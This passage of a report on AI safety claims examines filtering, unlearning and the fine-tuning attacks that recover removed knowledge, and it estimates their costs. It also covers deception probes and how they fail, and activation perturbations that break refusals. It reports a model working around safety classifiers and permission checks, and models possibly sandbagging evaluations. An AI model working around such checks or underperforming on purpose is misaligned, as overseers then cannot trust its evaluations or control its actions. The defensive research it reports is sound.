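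In another experiment, they fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its average score on viral proteins, a correlation between predicted and measured effects, rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between them shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09. Most of the gain was therefore general skill at the task. Comparing the fine-tuned filtered model with the unfiltered model before fine-tuning would show 63% of the gap closed, as if the filtered model had recovered knowledge about viruses from data that contained none. This is why a comparison model has to receive the same training as the model under test.

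These results may be consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered language models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous text. The models may have resisted only because the attack stopped a little too early. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters used about 13 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations). The largest protein model needed a similar amount, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, to catch up.

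Maiwald and colleagues go further and treat the 305 million tokens as enough to undo the filter, at a cost of about $50. O'Brien and colleagues don't describe their result that way, but the papers differ mostly in how they define success. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with safeguards that fail much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues judge it by the cost to an attacker.

Other differences between the experiments could matter. The protein models only had to predict sequences like those in the fine-tuning data, while the language models had to answer questions about facts. To fine-tune a language model, an attacker may also have to spend far more on training text than on computing, while most of the protein sequences are free.

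Teaching larger models the missing knowledge may take more computation. The computation the protein models needed to catch up rose about tenfold or more between 150 million and 650 million parameters, and three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion. Each model was trained only once, so this trend can't safely be extended to models hundreds of times larger.

### Making a model harder to teach

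Developers can also try to make new knowledge harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) trained language models from scratch on filtered data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the filtered-out documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous topic. To measure the effect, they counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

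A model with about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, or 20 times as many. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised the requirement to only 0.15 million. Suppression made a bigger difference in larger models. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed about three times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression did little harm to other abilities, although the suppressed model was somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

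The suppressed model was therefore harder to teach than the filtered one, even though it had processed some of the removed medical documents during training and the filtered model had not.

The attacks cost very little in absolute terms. The table compares them, counting six operations per parameter per token and, for the medical experiments, using the price of computing that Maiwald and colleagues assumed.

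| Attack | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | Computation, exaFLOPs | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues: filtered for hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 13 | $50 | Model resisted |
| Maiwald and colleagues: filtered for viral proteins | 3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 | Caught up |
| Glarou and Jaggi: filtered for medicine | 1 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0006 | 0.2 cents | Caught up |
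| Glarou and Jaggi: filtered and suppressed | 1 billion | 2.09 million | 0.013 | 4 cents | Caught up |

The twentyfold increase offers little protection, because it only raises the cost from a fraction of a cent to four cents. These sums cover a single successful run and leave out the trial and error needed to find good settings.

The medical figures are so low partly because a model counts as having caught up once it predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does. Medical papers have a distinctive style, and a model can probably get much better at predicting them by learning that style before it learns much medicine. The suppressed models reached this point well before the end of the longest attacks, but at the end they were still behind the filtered models on tests of medical knowledge. An attacker who wants usable knowledge may therefore have to pay considerably more than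 four cents, and a developer who quotes a recovery cost should say which test the recovered model has to pass.

### The gap between tested and best performance

Capability evaluations can also miss knowledge in a model, even if nobody has removed anything from it. The elicitation gap is C − M, where M is the tester's best score and C is the best score anyone could get with the attacker's budget.

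Nobody can measure the whole gap, because C is unknown, but a tester can reveal part of it by trying stronger methods. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, multiple-choice prompts recovered the forgotten answers from the NPO model 47.5% of the time, and fake system instructions did so 87.5% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the multiple-choice prompts would have reported a recovery rate at least 40 percentage points too low.

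*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports the standard WMDP score for five unlearning methods and two open-weight models, alongside the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of jailbreaks achieves. A developer could report capability evaluations in the same way, giving the ordinary score, the highest score, and a list of the methods used to try to raise it.

A tester who tries ten methods can reasonably take the highest overall score, because luck adds only a couple of points when the test has a thousand questions. Counting a question as correct if any of the ten methods gets it right would be a serious mistake, because a model that guessed independently each time among four options would score 94%.

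Unlearning experiments can also show how good a tester's methods are, because the researchers know what the model could do before unlearning. A low score on a new model means little if the method used recovers only half of an ability known to be present in an unlearned model, and is more reassuring if it recovers nearly all of it. The comparison is imperfect because an ability suppressed by unlearning may respond to quite different methods from one that needs better tools or a longer attempt. A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case a tester could try many ordinary prompts without getting closer to what the model can really do.

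### A laboratory trial with novices

Even the best elicited score doesn't measure how much a person could achieve with the model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together represented a virology workflow.

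Only about four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core workflow, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group with the internet alone. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without.

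The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models reducing the success rate by about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times the original. A developer could cite the trial as evidence against a very large effect on novices, but it would be wrong to cite it as evidence of no effect.

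The trial has an advantage over any question-and-answer test because it includes everything that happens between a correct answer and a finished experiment. A novice has to ask the right question, recognise a mistake in the reply and carry out the steps by hand. But this also makes the result depend on who took part and which models they used. People who are better at using language models might have got more help from them, and the models of 2026 are considerably more capable than those of mid-2025.

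The trial can't settle whether language models help people complete the whole workflow, mainly because so few participants succeeded. A simple calculation from the completion rates gives a 95% interval from about 9 percentage points worse with language models to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the internet group's rate of 6.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

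## What a probe reading shows

A developer who reports that a probe found no sign of deception has usually tested the probe on a few datasets and one version of a model. Users will send other prompts, and the developer will soon change the model. A low reading supports a safety claim only if the probe still works on those prompts and on the changed model.

### Unfamiliar kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether one probe can detect many kinds of deception, using ten datasets of replies by the small open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline probe, taken from earlier work, relied on a pair of instructions that told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.984 on one dataset to 0.374 on another. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to score honest replies higher than lies.

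In one example, the model was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and play down problems if necessary. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software issues before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the baseline probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that this probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. A probe built from instructions about overt lies scored the same answer as honest.

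The researchers trained probes on more than 50 other pairs of instructions. The best all-round probe, which they chose with a small set of held-out examples, raised the average AUROC by 0.032. When they instead chose the best probe for each dataset from those aimed at a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, the average rose by 0.108.

The larger gain is an upper bound, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results on that dataset. But luck doesn't explain all of the gain. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The researchers also generated new examples of 16 known types of deception. The probe for each type beat the baseline on 12 of them, but ranked among the top three probes on only eight.

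Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a developer should state which kind of deception it is worried about and use a probe matched to that kind. The choice of instructions accounts for most of the variance in the probes' performance, so it deserves most of the effort. This advice makes the claim about internal states narrower and easier to test, but a developer can't match a probe to a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

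The researchers also suggest running several specialised probes together. Sixteen probes with a 1% false-alarm rate each could flag as many as 16% of honest replies, though the real figure would be lower because many of the probes' scores rise and fall together.

A matched probe also needs examples of the threat, and real ones may be scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A developer who catches a model misbehaving a few times might therefore be able to train a useful probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept for a language model, and that their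 success doesn't guarantee success with complex misbehaviour.

### Instructions to deceive and deceptive replies

Probes can fail on new data because they have learned to detect the instruction to deceive. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on five deception probes, three of which had a perfect AUROC on data like their training examples. On two other datasets, the best probe reached 0.992 and 0.706. In the training data and the easier dataset, whether a reply is deceptive depends on the context, so an honest and a deceptive example can contain the same reply. In the harder dataset, it depends on the content of the reply. A probe for a larger model reached 0.964 on the harder dataset in earlier work, so model size may also matter.

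*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that its probes detect whether a model is working under deceptive instructions, but can't distinguish successful deception from failed deception. A developer could still use such a probe to catch a model that has deceptive instructions but happens to answer correctly. It would help less with the incomplete safety checklist, where nobody told the model to deceive. The study also found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes of style, but adding four styles to the training data made probes work better on styles they hadn't been trained on.

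### Information that a probe leaves unused

Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe did poorly on sandbagging, although the activations contained the information it needed. They found the same pattern with two datasets about a model that conceals insider trading. The probe's AUROCs were 0.706 and 0.874, while probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.936.

To find out what went wrong, they broke the role-play activations down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. They then searched for a small set of components that would let a probe trained on role-play work on each new dataset, and found that 8 to 15 were enough. With these sets, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily were mostly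 not the ones that helped on the new datasets.

This search used labelled examples of the new deception, which a developer usually lacks. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried to choose the components without them:

1. For each component, find the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values.
2. Ask a language model to describe the difference and to rate how well it would carry over to other situations.
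3. Repeat the rating, and keep only the components that get the top score both times.

A probe restricted to the remaining 19 components closed 78% of the gap on the harder insider-trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging, where its AUROC was 0.662. The method therefore helped least on the deception that differed most from the training data, where a developer would need it most. The experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and one training dataset, so the percentages may not hold for other models.

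### Thresholds on new data

The internal-state claim also depends on a threshold, which may fail on new data even if the probe still ranks prompts fairly well. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words. One prompt asks how to kill a computer process and another how to kill a person. He set each threshold to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, then applied it to OR-Bench, another public benchmark. The thresholds caught only 19 to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, because those prompts scored lower overall.

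The AUROCs fell less sharply, from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench. For one of the four models, the probe's AUROC on OR-Bench was only 0.03 higher than that of a classifier given just the text of the prompt. A developer who wants credit for reading the model's internal states should therefore also report how well a text classifier does on the same data.

### When the developer changes the model

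Developers often keep a probe fixed while they update the model. Tsatsos found that this can work when he applied his probes unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat version and a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

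Some geometry explains why such a rotation does so little damage. Let d′ be the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the spread of the scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.09. In the simplest case, a rotation by 30 degrees multiplies d′ by cos 30°, or 0.87, which gives 1.81 and an AUROC of about 0.90. The measured losses were smaller still, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

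In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) reports much worse results. He tested four kinds of probe on two small chat models, at six layers and after up to twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of 840 cases. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights did so in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. The table gives the results for each kind of probe over all updates, including quantization.

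| What the probe detects | Cases where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

For harmful requests and high-stakes situations, a small drop in AUROC came with a much larger loss of recall.

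The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the most stable probe in the table used XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that XSTest probes clearly got worse after fine-tuning on refusals, though not after quantization alone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the performance of probes on a model still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. A developer should therefore test a probe again after any fine-tuning.

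Duan also offers a repair that requires no new labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since he counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the probes for personal information and harmful requests recovered almost completely. In most cases, then, the updated model still contained the information, and the old probe was reading the wrong direction.

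Training a model against a fixed probe can make the probe unreliable, because the score may fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a probe that works well on new inputs can produce mostly false alarms if the harm is rare. Suppose that one response in 100,000 is harmful, and that a probe catches 95% of harmful responses and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a million responses, the probe catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful ones on average and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

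The share of alarms that are real is the probe's precision:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of responses that are harmful. The AUROC doesn't depend on π, so it can't reveal this problem. Neither can a balanced test set. If half of the test responses were harmful, as in Tyagi and Heimersheim's tests, the same probe would have a precision of 99%.

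Better recall would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. A probe that caught every harmful response would find, on average, only half a case more, and it would still raise the same 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 harmless responses. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the developer would need to test the probe on more than 300,000 harmless responses without a single false alarm.

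The example also assumes a higher recall than Zhang and colleagues measured. When they tested a probe on agents' false reports, it detected only 19% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. At that recall, the example would have about two true detections alongside the 10,000 false alarms.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system blocks every flagged response, about 1,050 users lose a harmless answer for each harmful one it stops. Few companies would accept that for an ordinary chat assistant, though it might be reasonable if each harmful response could cause a disaster.

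The same probe is much more useful for choosing cases to review. A random sample of 10,000 responses would contain a harmful one only about a tenth of the time, while the 10,000 flagged responses contain nine or ten. At two minutes each, a person would need about 330 hours to read the flagged responses, compared with 33,000 for the full million. A second classifier could shorten the list further. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 100 false alarms and nine real cases would remain. But in practice, both may well flag a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

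A developer can also raise precision by checking only the responses where harm is most likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for fraud defences, such as checking only high-value transfers. Suppose 10,000 of the million responses concern chemistry, including all ten harmful ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe run only on the chemistry responses would raise about 100 false alarms.

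But harmless chemistry questions resemble the harmful ones, so the false-alarm rate on them may be much higher. Tsatsos's probes flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that rate would produce more than 3,000 false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect for detectors of hijacked agents. With attacks in 2% of runs, one detector had a precision of 11.7% when the other runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult cases. Developers who report precision should therefore say which harmless examples the test included, as well as how rare the harm was.

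The base rate also affects how to interpret an unflagged response. In the original example, the probe leaves about 990,000 responses unflagged, of which 0.5 are harmful on average. The risk for an unflagged response is about one in two million, compared with one in 100,000 before the reading. Most of the confidence in that response comes from the rarity of harm. If the probe's recall is only 20% for the kind of harm involved, eight of the ten harmful responses go unflagged, and the reading barely changes the risk.

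### What happens under a small push

A probe reading describes a model's activations as they are, so it may not show how easily someone could change them. Jiang and colleagues examined this with their three altered models, which refuse harmful requests until someone slightly changes their activations. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what a static audit can certify and what an intervention can cause.

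The first tests were two static audits. The behavioural audit used 60 direct harmful requests, 15 requests in simple jailbreaks and some harmless questions. On the direct requests, the altered models were at least as safe as the originals. On the jailbreak requests, the altered Llama model complied with 5 of the 15 and the original with none, but the altered Gemma model did slightly better than its original.

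For the second audit, the researchers trained a probe on each original model to tell refusals from compliant replies, then applied it without retraining to the altered version. The altered models looked like the originals by this measure too. The probe's AUROC was above 0.999 on both versions of every model, and the average gap between its scores for refusals and compliant replies differed by at most 0.002 between versions.

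The interventions gave a different result. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers searched for a perturbation at one middle layer that would make the model start its reply by agreeing. They limited the perturbation to 6% of the activations' usual size. As a control, they added random perturbations of the same size. A judge model counted the harmful replies.

| Model | Direct requests, no perturbation | Targeted perturbation | Random perturbation |
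|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, altered | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, altered | 0% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 13% | 48% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, altered | 5% | 82% | 7% |

Random perturbations served as controls, since any disturbance might break a model's refusals. They produced harmful replies to at most 12% of requests, and no more often in the altered models than in the originals. The altered models are therefore vulnerable to perturbations in particular directions. A weak intervention can also mislead, since an auditor who tried only random perturbations would have passed all six models.

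Other interventions gave consistent results. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, the altered models reached 80% compliance after 5 steps, while the originals took 10 to 25 on average. The researchers also copied the altered models' middle-layer activations into the originals, which then gave harmful replies to 17 to 55% of 60 requests, compared with 0 to 13% when given their own activations. The altered models' internal states were therefore enough to cause harmful replies.

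Jiang and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can't certify this kind of robustness, even together with a static probe. Their evidence about static probes is narrower than that conclusion, because they tested only one probe per model. That probe read the activations during the reply, when a refusal by an altered model looks like any other refusal. A probe that read the activations at the end of the prompt might have flagged the altered models. On a scale where the original model is at 0 and an openly harmful one is at 1, the altered models were at 0.98 or 0.99 at that point in the middle layer, even for requests they went on to refuse. The researchers reply that they needed the openly harmful model to construct the scale, and an auditor who only observes wouldn't have one.

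The behavioural audit was also fairly weak. The altered Llama model gave harmful replies to 52% of 25 requests when an automated search chose text to add to the prompt, compared with 16% for the original. A stronger test of outputs could therefore also have found a difference, at least for Llama.

A developer who releases a model's weights could respond with the stronger claim that harmful replies stay rare under every perturbation up to a stated size. As with the other claims, one counterexample would refute it, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it. The claim matters much less for a model that people can use only through a chat window, since they can't change its activations directly. Jiang and colleagues recommend interventions for developers, auditors with access to the weights, and open-weight models, and they don't claim that prompting alone can exploit the weakness.

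The researchers also looked for an audit gap in models they had not altered. They tested four publicly released models with safety training, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 60 harmful requests. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear effect. It gave harmful replies to 16 requests after a push in a chosen direction and to 8 after a push of the same size in a random direction.

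## Whether one claim can stand in for another

None of the three claims implies either of the others, even when the tests and probes behind them are accurate. A developer can't test every prompt, so it may want to support the output claim with evidence for one of the others, such as evidence that its model never learned the restricted laboratory procedure or that a probe finds no plan to help with it.

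### A counterexample for each pair

A model that knows a dangerous procedure but always refuses to explain it has safe outputs without lacking the knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, comes close to this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1, which is open only to vetted users, but different safeguards. Fable blocks biology tasks that Mythos will do for an approved laboratory, even though both have the same knowledge in their weights. Refusals can also keep the developer from seeing what a model knows. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of the model without these safeguards, because refusals lowered the scores.

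Missing knowledge doesn't guarantee safe outputs. Suppose a user has a copy of the procedure in a language they can't read. A model that never learned the procedure can still translate the copy, put the steps in order and answer questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biological threats when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. The knowledge-absence claim therefore has to exclude prompts that contain the answers. If supplying a document counted as eliciting knowledge the model already had, no model that can read would count as ignorant of anything.

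A model that has been misled can produce harmful output while a probe for harmful intent reads low. Suppose an attacker forges a licence, and the model explains every step of a dangerous procedure as it would to a real licence holder. The probe correctly stays low because nothing in the model represents a plan to do harm. The low reading also isn't evidence of missing knowledge, since the model knows the procedure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

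Safe outputs don't imply a low probe reading. A model may recognise a request as harmful and decline it, and a probe for recognised harm fires on that request. The developer could switch to a probe for a plan to help, but this can also fire when the outputs are safe. For example, a model might try to explain the procedure without ever having learned it, and write confident nonsense. Nobody could carry out the procedure from that reply, so the reply doesn't break the developer's rule, but the probe correctly detects a plan to help.

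The table assumes a perfect probe for a plan to help with something harmful.

| Model | Outputs are safe | Knowledge is absent | Probe stays low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the procedure and refuses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never learned it, but a user supplies the document | No | Yes | Either |
| Knows it and believes a forged licence | No | No | Yes |
| Never learned it, tries to help and writes nonsense | Yes | Yes | No |

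### When missing knowledge does make outputs safe

If a model writes a usable description of the procedure, the facts in it came from the weights, from something the model read while answering, or from luck. A developer can therefore get from missing knowledge to safe outputs by adding three premises:

- **Fixed weights:** nobody changes the model after the test, or any change that restores the knowledge costs more than the attacker can spend.
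- **No outside source:** no prompt, search result or attached file gives the model the missing facts.
- **Harm that needs this knowledge:** every output that the predicate H counts as harmful contains facts that the model lacks.

Under these premises, the model can give a correct procedure only by luck. If the procedure depends on k independent choices, and the model has probability g of getting each one right, the chance that it gets them all right is g^k. With ten choices and four options for each, pure guessing gives 0.25^10, or about one in a million. If the model does slightly better than chance, at 30% per choice, the figure rises to about six in a million. A user who asked repeatedly would also have to recognise the correct reply.

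However, a model that knows 7% of the answers on a four-option multiple-choice test and guesses the rest also scores about 30%. If what it knows includes all ten choices in the procedure, it can write out the procedure every time, which it couldn't do with a 30% chance of getting each choice right. The test therefore has to cover the facts that the procedure needs, because an average over the whole topic could hide whether the model knows them.

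The fixed-weights premise is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights secure. The premise about outside sources is much harder to defend, since any user can paste in a document. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could make use of this by training the model without dual-use knowledge and connecting it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. A model needs the missing knowledge to give someone the restricted procedure, but it can leave a step out of a safety checklist without it.

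Inferring harmless actions from a low probe reading requires different premises. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes an argument in which the developer first argues that a model would internally represent whether its actions are safe, and then that the model believes its actions are harmless. If both are true and the model's beliefs are correct, its actions are harmless. The argument fails in the forged licence case because the model's belief is false. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to need fundamental research advances before using this argument for advanced systems.

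### The output predicate and the prompts return

A developer might still prefer one of the other claims because it seems to avoid the problem of defining harmful output. But a knowledge test grades answers, so it needs an output predicate too. For a test with n questions, the score is

S(e) = (1/n) × the sum of K(q, y) over all questions,

where K(q, y) is 1 if the answer y to question q matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

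K does the same job as H but can be far simpler. On a multiple-choice test, a program only has to compare two letters. Two graders will always agree, and the grade doesn't depend on who reads the answer or what they plan to do with it. The developer also knows every question in advance. These advantages shrink as the test gets closer to measuring the harm itself.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The grading is simple, but other details of the test still matter. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

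Another test asks the model to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening that companies use to catch dangerous orders. An automatic grader has to judge each design. Anthropic plans to stop using the test and warns that the grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that wouldn't work. Judges that look for harmful replies make the same two kinds of mistakes.

Anthropic also asked specialists to work with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0, meaning its help added nothing to textbooks or a simple web search. Experts using the same scale therefore disagreed about whether the model gives meaningful help with chemical weapons, though they may have worked on different scenarios. The rating is more closely related to the harm than a multiple-choice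 score is, but it has most of the vagueness of the original output predicate.

The knowledge-absence claim also depends on prompts, because it covers every elicitation procedure within a budget, and writing a clever prompt is one such procedure. But a tester doesn't have to find the cleverest prompt, since fine-tuning the model on examples of the task may bring out the same ability more reliably. Clymer and colleagues called this kind of fine-tuning the gold standard for showing that a model can't do something, at least by strategies that appear in the training examples.

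The internal-state claim also covers every input x in X, and using a probe doesn't make X any smaller. A probe whose score stays low on a large sample of prompts may still give a high score on the next one. The developer also still has to define harm, because training the probe requires examples labeled as harmful or harmless, and mistakes in those labels carry over to the probe.

Checking a prompt with a probe takes only one pass through the model. The probe value can also show how close the prompt came to the threshold, whereas a tester can't tell from one harmless reply whether the next might be harmful. A tester with access to the weights can also calculate which changes to the activations would raise the probe value fastest, then search for prompts that cause those changes.

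The quantifier matters less if the developer uses the probe as a monitor. The probe then runs on the prompts people actually send, so the developer no longer needs to know before release how it would behave on all other prompts. The developer still needs to know how often the probe misses harm, and an attacker will look for prompts where it does.

### Matching the claim to the release

The claim a developer needs depends on what other people can do to the model. When the weights are public, users can remove the filters and the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Readers can infer little about these versions from an output claim about the original model. A low probe reading has the same weakness, since nobody has to run the probe on the modified versions.

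The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend research on staged releases, in which the developer gives limited access first and watches for unexpected uses.

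The best claim for an open-weight model is that the hazardous knowledge is missing and would take more resources to restore than the attacker has. This may be hard to establish for the restricted procedure. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to give more durable protection when it removes a whole field of science than when it removes a niche topic, and that one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. A developer might have to remove much of the ordinary chemistry that students need, and one unwilling to do that should probably keep the weights private.

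The output claim suits a hosted model behind filters better, because most attackers can change only the prompt and the developer can improve the filters after a failure. The claim should describe the whole system, since the same weights can behave differently in different products. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions used on claude.ai improved the results. A claim that leaves out those instructions and the filters could be false even if the product is reasonably safe.

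Filters also let the developer serve users with different needs, which it couldn't do if it removed the knowledge. But they block some harmless requests too, which Anthropic accepted when it chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters. This approach depends on keeping the weights secret, because anyone who stole the weights would get the knowledge without the filters.

Missing knowledge offers less protection when an agent has tools, because the agent can look things up. The harm may also be an action rather than a text, so the developer needs a claim about what the agent does over a whole task. Monitors can enforce exact rules about listed actions, but nobody can list every harmful action in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI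 paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and now recommends that tests match the kind and length of tasks the model will do in real use.

Small risks add up over a long task. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and cases were independent, an agent that needed 1,000 completions for a task would have a 9.5% chance of doing this at least once. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, so a probe for malicious intent might have missed every case.

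Probes are still useful for agents when they look for unwanted actions more broadly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses classifiers that read activations at every token the model writes. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Half an hour may be too long if the agent can do serious damage in seconds. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation it monitors. OpenAI can use it without claiming that the model has no harmful intent.

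### The claims developers publish

Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments about AI into four categories:

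- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it couldn't do so given the measures around it, such as filters and monitors.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it consistently behaves well.
- **Deference:** other AI systems, which have earned trust, judge it to be safe.

An inability argument is the form of knowledge-absence claim closest to the harm, because it concerns whole tasks. Control arguments support an output claim about the complete system. A trustworthiness argument can rest on what the model internally represents or on tests of its behaviour. If it rests on tests, it is an output claim about the model.

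The inability argument has the most detailed structure. The developer has to show all of the following:

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has identified ways of using the unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, and a model that fails them couldn't carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks need.
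5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, despite any changes to it.
6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies.

Clymer and colleagues single out the last condition as potentially hard to justify. Attackers can connect a model to other software that makes it more capable, and the red team probably won't find the best way to do this. The developer can argue that such improvements will be small, or promise to watch for them and test again. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first, then on control and trustworthiness arguments as models became more capable.

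Anthropic's September 2026 system card shows the company partway through this change. The card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

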